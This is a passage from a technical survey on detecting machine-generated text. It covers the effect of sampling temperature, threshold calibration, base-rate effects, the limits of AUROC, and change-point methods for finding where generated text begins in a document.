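*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) is one of the few studies to test higher temperatures. For a detector that computes its features with GPT-2, it reports an AUROC of 0.878 at T = 0.1, 0.883 at T = 1.0 and 0.870 at T = 1.6. The result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the texts as generated by GPT-2, but one of the two test sets is named after GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other covers many models. The experimenters may have changed the temperature of the GPT-2 model that computes the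 features rather than that of the generators.

### Choosing the training temperatures

The training set should cover the full range of temperatures that may occur in use, including those high enough to produce garbled text. For a small base model without truncation, a reasonable choice is 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with smaller steps around 1 because the differences from human text are smallest there. *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2025) found that simple word-count classifiers were also weakest near T = 1 and improved as the temperature moved away in either direction.

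For a post-trained model, the temperature range may need to extend to 2.0. If the generator might use truncation, the training set also needs samples generated with truncation, preferably at several temperatures.

To test transfer, the builder can leave one or more temperatures out of training and measure recall on them. Leaving out 1.05 tests whether the classifier can interpolate between the training temperatures. Leaving out 1.2 and 1.3 is a harder test because the classifier has to extrapolate.

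### When the human texts change

The mixture classifier's accuracy fell to 72% on human news from another collection, CCNews, as described in the first section, even though the classifier had seemed to solve the problem of temperature.

The generated texts had not changed, so the classifier still caught at least 92% of them. If half of the test texts were human, it must have labelled only 44% to 52% of those correctly and called the rest machine-written. (The new articles must have replaced all the human test texts. Replacing only the news, about a tenth of them, would have cost at most about five percentage points.)

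Dubois and colleagues conclude that the classifier had mostly overfitted its human training texts. It had seen generated text from 37 settings, but only one fixed collection of about 1,000 human texts. A rule that labelled everything unlike this collection as generated would have worked throughout training and failed on CCNews. The classifier would then be partly a test of how familiar a text was, as described in the first section.

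Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found the same pattern. They trained a BERT-based classifier on the RAID benchmark and tested it on two other collections. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of human texts that the classifier labels as generated.

| Test texts | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 98.9% | 11.8% |
| CHEAT (academic abstracts) | 99.2% | 45.7% |
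| M4 (mixed sources) | 58.7% | 25.8% |

RAID also contains academic abstracts, so a familiar genre did not prevent false alarms. Sandhan and colleagues then trained a model to place texts of the same class close together. This model did much better on CHEAT, with 98% recall and 2% false alarms, but detected only 4% of the generated texts in M4.

Human writing also changes over time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg measured the effect in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), using single sentences from the abstracts of scientific papers. A classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from that year as machine-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020, although the genre was the same.

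Changing the generator mainly lowers recall. In the same study, a classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b. Pangram, a commercial detector, was near-perfect on older models but identified only 34% of abstracts from GPT 5.4 as fully or partly machine-written when that model came out. Pangram's own test at the time gave 99.5%, and Ren, Raghavan and Garg suggest that differences in text length, prompts or data could explain the gap. An updated version of the detector did much better.

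A classifier trained on human and model endings of the same documents may still fail on another publisher's texts, so at least one test set should use human texts from a different source.

The builder can use recent documents to avoid text that the generator has memorised, but a recent web page may itself be machine-written. For a recent generator, the builder may have to pay people to write new passages, and paid writing may differ from ordinary writing too.

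### Setting the threshold on real continuations

A classifier's output needs a threshold before it can flag anything. The natural choice, p = 0.5, is right only if half of the passages are generated and both kinds of error are equally costly. It is safer to choose a tolerable false alarm rate and find the threshold that produces it:

1. Set aside real continuations that played no part in training. They should come from the source where the detector will work and have the same lengths as the passages it will judge.
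2. Run the detector on them exactly as in use, with the prefix either kept as context or removed.
3. Sort the scores from high to low. For a false alarm rate of 1% with 1,000 texts, put the threshold at the tenth-highest score.
4. Measure recall at this threshold separately for each temperature. An average could hide a temperature at which the detector catches almost nothing.

For a probability score such as Binoculars, the permitted false alarms have to be divided between a lower and an upper threshold.

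The precision of the threshold depends on the number of real texts used to set it. With 1,000 independent texts, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms will usually give between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 texts, the only possible threshold for 1% is the highest score, and the true rate could be between almost zero and 3.6%. Several passages from one document give less information than the same number from different documents, because their scores tend to be similar.

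This procedure uses no generated text, so the false alarm rate doesn't depend on guessing the temperature correctly. Setting the threshold from generated text is riskier. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) does this to limit the share of generated texts missed, using a theory that assumes the generator's exact probabilities. When the sampling temperature differed from the assumed one, the distribution of scores kept its shape but shifted upwards, so the share missed stayed well below the limit. Temperatures below 1 would shift the scores upwards in this way. A raised temperature should shift them downwards, and the detector could then miss far more generated texts than the limit allows.

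### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a correctly set threshold can produce mostly false flags when generated text is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 passages are generated, and the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It catches 90 of the 100 generated passages and flags 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of passages that are generated, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

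πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table uses a recall of 90% throughout.

| Generated passages | False alarm rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

Half the texts in a test set are often generated, which makes published figures look better than results in practice. On CHEAT, 68% of the flags from Sandhan's BERT classifier were correct. If only 1% of the abstracts had been generated, 2% of the flags would have been correct at the same recall and false alarm rate.

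The classifier's probabilities need the same correction, because training on equal numbers of generated and non-generated passages builds in the assumption that half of all passages are generated. Under that assumption, an output of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If only 1% of passages are generated, those odds must be divided by 99, which gives a probability of about 16%.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common generated text is. Ren, Raghavan and Garg applied an existing estimator, trained on abstracts from 2010, to sentences written by people in 2020. It attributed 15.1% of them to language models, although the true figure should have been close to zero.

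### How AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the average recall over false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% are only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the classifier with the higher AUROC can be the worse detector for practical use. It compares RoBERTa classifiers trained on different benchmarks and tested on FAID, a collection of academic texts. The one trained on a benchmark called MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of generated texts at a 1% false alarm rate. The one trained on peer reviews had a lower AUROC, 0.785, but caught 34% at the same false alarm rate.

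Changes of subject had a similar effect. The same study trained classifiers on nine of the ten kinds of text in the MAGE benchmark, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. AUROC averaged 0.934, but the classifiers gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-generated. Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If human texts score 0.96 and generated ones 0.999, every generated text ranks above every human one, but a threshold of 0.95 flags them all as generated.

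Resetting the threshold for each new kind of text, so that 1% of its human texts caused false alarms, gave an average recall of 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when the test texts came from the same mixture as the training texts. Human texts from a new source can therefore correct the false alarm rate without any generated examples, but recall remains lower.

Further adaptation can recover some of this loss. In the study, the classifiers were adjusted with ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text, and the adjusted and original versions were then combined. Recall rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, while AUROC rose only from 0.934 to 0.947.

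Ren, Raghavan and Garg used a form of test-time adaptation, which adapted their classifiers without labelling any of the new texts. Their method takes known generated texts and an unlabelled batch of the texts to be judged. It estimates what share of the batch is generated, sets aside that share with the highest scores, and trains the classifier to separate the rest from the known generated texts. It repeats these steps as the classifier improves. The share of human sentences labelled correctly stayed close to 90% from 2010 to 2020, but the adapted classifier was worse at catching generated text.

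The method also works in reverse, with known human texts and an unlabelled batch that includes a new generator's output. That version could in principle adapt to an unknown temperature, but the study didn't test this. It would need a batch of passages generated with similar sampling settings, so it couldn't be used on a single suspicious suffix.

### A checklist for reported results

The table lists what to look for in a reported result, with the mixture classifier of Dubois and colleagues as an example.

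| Item | What to check | Mixture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Is it a base or post-trained model, and did the detector train on its text? | Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, used for both training and testing |
| Temperature | What range did the test cover, and which values were absent from training? | 0.5 to 1.3, with none absent |
| Truncation | Which rule applied, and did it come before or after temperature? | Several rules, never combined with a changed temperature |
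| Length | How many tokens did the detector read? | Generated texts of up to 512 tokens |
| Human source | Did the test include a source absent from training? | Yes, and accuracy fell to 72% |
| Direction of the score | Does a high or a low score indicate generated text, and does this hold at every temperature? | Learned from labels on both sides of T = 1 |
| Recall at a fixed false alarm rate | What share did the detector catch at 1% or less? | Not given, only accuracy and AUROC |

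The missing recall figure matters even for a result this strong, because an accuracy of 0.96 on a test set that is half human-written is compatible with any false alarm rate from 0 to 8%. If 1% of passages were generated, the share of flagged passages that were actually generated could range from 11% to 100%.

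## Finding where the generated part begins

The earlier sections mostly assume that the passage to be judged is already marked off. In practice, a document may begin with real text and switch to sampled text at an unknown point. Averaging scores over the whole document dilutes the evidence, as pooling activations does, and doesn't locate the switch. Change-point detection looks for the position where the scores before and after differ most.

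### Scanning for a change

1. Score every token, for example by its surprisal, with all the earlier text as context.
2. At each possible boundary, compare the average score before it with the average after it. A difference between two long stretches is stronger evidence than the same difference between short ones. The usual statistic, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), allows for this. For a boundary after token t in a text of n tokens, it is

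C(t) = √( t(n − t)/n ) · | average of tokens 1 to t − average of tokens t + 1 to n |

3. Take the position with the largest C as the estimated boundary.
4. Report a boundary only if this largest value exceeds a threshold that allows for the number of positions tried.

A running sum gives the same result. If R(t) is the sum, over the first t tokens, of each token's surprisal minus the passage's average surprisal, then C(t) is |R(t)| divided by the square root in the formula.

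Here is an example with invented surprisals. Suppose real passages average 3.0 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between tokens. A passage consists of ten real tokens and six sampled ones:

1, 3, 2, 4, 0, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 7, 4, 6, 4

The real part happens to be easy to predict, with an average of 1.8, and the sampled part averages 5.0. The whole passage averages 3.0, so a detector that used only this average would find nothing unusual, even with both an upper and a lower threshold.

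| Boundary after token | Running sum | C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | −8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | −10 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −12 | 6.2 |
| 11 | −9 | 4.9 |
| 12 | −9 | 5.2 |
| 14 | −4 | 3.0 |

The running sum reaches its lowest point at the true boundary, where C is 6.2, or 4.1 standard deviations.

If the boundary had been chosen in advance, C would exceed 2.6 standard deviations by chance 1% of the time. The scan tried 15 positions, and dividing the 1% among them raises the threshold to 3.4, which the example still exceeds. With 1,000 positions, the threshold would be 4.4. These figures assume normally distributed averages and are stricter than necessary because neighbouring positions share most of their tokens.

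As with a classifier, it is safer to set the threshold using human-written passages of the same length. The threshold then also accounts for changes within human writing, such as a move from narrative to a list of names.

C ignores the sign of the difference, so the scan works whether the sampled text is too predictable or too surprising. It fails only when the two averages are equal, which happens near the crossing temperature.

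### How precisely a scan can place the boundary

The change in the example is unusually large. In real text, the average surprisal shifts at the boundary by much less than surprisal varies from token to token. The table assumes a standard deviation of 2.5, independent tokens and a boundary in the middle of the text. The second column gives the length at which C reaches 4 standard deviations on average. The last column, the variance divided by the square of the shift, indicates how far off the estimated boundary may be.

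| Shift in average surprisal | Total tokens needed | Scale of the position error, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 1 | 400 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the perplexities given earlier imply a shift of about −0.25 at T = 0.9, 1.0 at T = 1.0 and 3.8 at T = 1.1. A scan would therefore need thousands of tokens at T = 0.9, about 400 at T = 1.0, and perhaps a few dozen at T = 1.1. These estimates are rough because a few extreme texts probably inflate the perplexities.

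Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, proved a limit on the position error. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

σ² · log(N/p) / (shift)²

where σ² is the variance of the scores, N is the number of scored units and p is the accepted chance of failure. They also proved that no method using the same scores can do better by more than a constant factor. A longer document therefore makes it easier to detect that a change occurred but not to place it. Distant tokens help to establish the two averages, but they don't help to choose between neighbouring positions.

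For documents with several boundaries, their algorithm scans many random stretches of the text. It picks the shortest stretch where C exceeds the threshold, splits the text at the best position within that stretch, and repeats the search on both parts. When the units are sentences, it gives more weight to long ones, whose scores are less noisy.

The test used human documents in which GPT-5-mini or Claude 4.5 had rewritten one part, leaving a single boundary. The error measure counts how often a sliding window contains the wrong number of boundaries, so 0 is perfect. The brackets give the average number of boundaries found.

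| Method | Wikipedia answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change-point detection | 0.19 (1.0) | 0.10 (2.7) | 0.28 (3.6) |
| Each sentence classified separately | 0.24 (1.9) | 0.70 (7.8) | 0.91 (13.5) |
| Segmentation by topic | 0.29 (0) | 0.31 (0) | 0.31 (0) |

Change-point detection clearly beats classifying each sentence separately, which reports a new boundary whenever a noisy score crosses the threshold. On stories, however, its error is only slightly lower than the topic method's, which found no boundaries. In another test on stories by GPT-5-mini, the error was lowest when Li and colleagues set the threshold so high that the algorithm almost never reported a boundary. The low error scores on stories are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm finds the right boundaries.

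### Sampled suffixes and spliced passages

Splicing two unrelated human documents together also creates a boundary, but a more obvious one, because the subject, the names and often the style change at once. The first tokens after the splice therefore have very high surprisal. A sampled suffix continues the subject and style of the prefix. If a base model writes it at T = 1, average surprisal starts near the level of real text and rises slowly. With a gradual slope instead of a step, the scan tends to place the boundary too late. Raising the temperature adds a step in surprisal at the first sampled token.

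People also find a splice easier to locate than a switch to generated text. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time and stop when they thought a machine had taken over. The students earned five points for the exact sentence, one fewer for each sentence they were late, and none for stopping early. When the passage switched to an unrelated news article, they averaged 2.75 out of a possible five points, more than for any of the language models. Their average across the whole study was 2.08, compared with 1.31 for random guessing.

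The students' reasons bear on the claim that sampled text keeps the syntax of its training data. Bad grammar was the least reliable reason for calling a sentence machine-written, while breaches of common sense and irrelevance were among the most reliable. Most of these texts came from GPT-2 XL with top-p at 0.4, which removes most of the unlikely words. Students did better without truncation, although a repetition penalty, which also makes text more surprising, applied throughout.

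### The smoothing window

Another way to find the generated part is to replace each token's score with the average over a window around it. A wider window reduces noise but blurs the boundary. If single-token scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, averaging over 15 independent tokens reduces it to 0.65, which is still larger than a shift of 0.5. Averaging over 101 tokens reduces it to 0.25, but the average then mixes the two sources for every token within 50 places of the boundary.

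Giving nearby tokens more weight reduces how much the average mixes the two sources near the boundary. If only two tokens separate a token from the boundary, a plain 15-token average centered on it puts a third of its weight on text from the other source. Triangular weights, which decline steadily with distance, reduce that share to 23% and raise the standard deviation only from 0.65 to 0.72.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text*, published in July 2026, uses triangular weights and sets the window size separately for each token. The window starts narrow and widens as long as the averages from all the sizes tried so far agree within their margins of error. A disagreement suggests the window has crossed a boundary.

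The researchers made mixed passages by dividing human-written stories, news articles and essays into blocks of sentences. They kept a random number of opening sentences in each block and had a model write the rest, so human and machine text alternated. The table gives the median AUROC for single tokens in stories continued by Gemma-2B, a small instruction-tuned model.

| Sentences per block | No smoothing | 15 tokens, equal weights | 15 tokens, triangular | Adaptive window |
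|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.848 |
| 16 | 0.604 | 0.887 | 0.928 | 0.948 |

A single token gives little evidence about which source wrote it. Smoothing across tokens helps most when each source writes in longer blocks, and the adaptive window is worth using only in the longest ones.

In the main comparison, with blocks of four sentences from Gemini, Grok and Claude models, the method scored between 0.842 and 0.887 and beat five other methods in eight of nine cases. Segmentation by topic scored only 0.52 to 0.56, as expected if the subject continues across the boundary. On documents that people had written with suggestions from GPT-3, the method scored 0.765 and the next best scored 0.703. A classifier trained on mixed restaurant and shop reviews scored 0.491 on these documents, no better than guessing.

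In one example, GPT-5 continued the first half of a well-known computer science abstract. The method labelled 204 of the 216 tokens correctly, and all 12 errors were human-written tokens labelled as machine-written.

The researchers also varied the temperature of Grok 4.1:

| Temperature | Stories | News | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.834 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| 0.6 | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.851 |
| 0.9 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

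None of these involves a raised temperature. The method divides the tokens into two groups and labels the group with higher scores, usually the more predictable one, as machine-written. Above the crossing temperature, it could therefore find the right boundary but swap the labels. When the generated part is known to come last, the labels can be assigned by position instead.

### When perplexity doesn't change

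A scan of average surprisal misses generated text that leaves the average unchanged, though other features may still change. For *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 16,000 documents in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 had replaced about 30% of the sentences. They rejected any replacement that changed the document's perplexity by more than 15 points. This limit is loose for documents with an average perplexity of about 9, but the averages in the four parts of the collection changed by only −1.3 to +0.3.

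The researchers measured success on single sentences with macro-F1, which accounts for missed sentences and false alarms in both classes and is 1 when every label is right. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.581 and Binoculars 0.667. The researchers' own model scored 0.940. It is a trained classifier that reads the whole document and has learned that neighbouring sentences usually share an author. When they trained it on news and tested it on biomedical text, or the reverse, it averaged 0.811.

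Part of this success may come from an accidental difference in sentence length: DeepSeek's sentences were about half as long as the human ones around them, and Kimi's were about a third shorter. The generators were also given the text on both sides of each gap, whereas a sampled continuation is based only on the text before it. The result suggests that a trained model could find a boundary near the crossing temperature, but a test with matched sentence lengths would be more convincing.

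### Asking the model that wrote the text

Researchers can also ask a model directly which part of a text it did not write. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six leading models write stories, then had the same model or a different one edit part of each story. The model that wrote the story had to identify the edited part. Across 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied considerably between pairs of models. Model A might recognise model B's edits well, while B had more difficulty recognising A's. Accuracy fell as stories grew longer, and edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

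A model's probabilities can show a change that its answer doesn't mention. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. In all 19 models tested, average surprisal over the next eight tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in untouched answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers mentioned that a word had been replaced, while far more became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which may explain part of the rise. Reading the probabilities therefore seems more promising for locating a boundary than asking the model, but the rise is small compared with the variation between single tokens.

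### Earlier results, 2020 to 2024

*RoFT* (2020) introduced a website with a game in which players try to stop at the sentence where the generated text begins. Dugan's team later used the site for a 2022 study, in which students chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Students who received a guide to typical machine errors, and course credit for high scores, improved with practice.

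Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, gave the same task to programs, which could read all ten sentences at once. They tested the programs on the original passages, mostly continued by GPT-2 and other early models, and on a new set continued by ChatGPT. The table shows how often each method found the exact sentence where the generated part begins.

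| Method | Original passages | ChatGPT passages |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Classifier using only sentence lengths | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| People | 22.6% | not tested |
| Classifier using perplexity from GPT-2 | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| Classifier using perplexity from Phi-1.5 | 29.7% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 49.6% | 54.6% |

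RoBERTa placed the boundary within one sentence of its true position in about 79% of passages in both sets. Kushnareva and colleagues found that classifiers based on perplexity tended to be more robust to a change of subject matter.

A 2024 competition showed how badly boundary detectors could fail on new material. In *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) asked teams to find the word at which a machine took over. The training texts were academic peer reviews continued by ChatGPT. The test added student essays, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models without warning. Thirty teams entered, and the winner combined several copies of XLNet, a pretrained language model, each trained from a different random start. The second-place system, described in *AIpom at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), missed the boundary by an average of 15.94 words. Another entry, described in *Transformer and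 Hybrid Deep Learning Based Models for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024), was off by an average of 8.34 words on the validation texts and 74.28 on the test.
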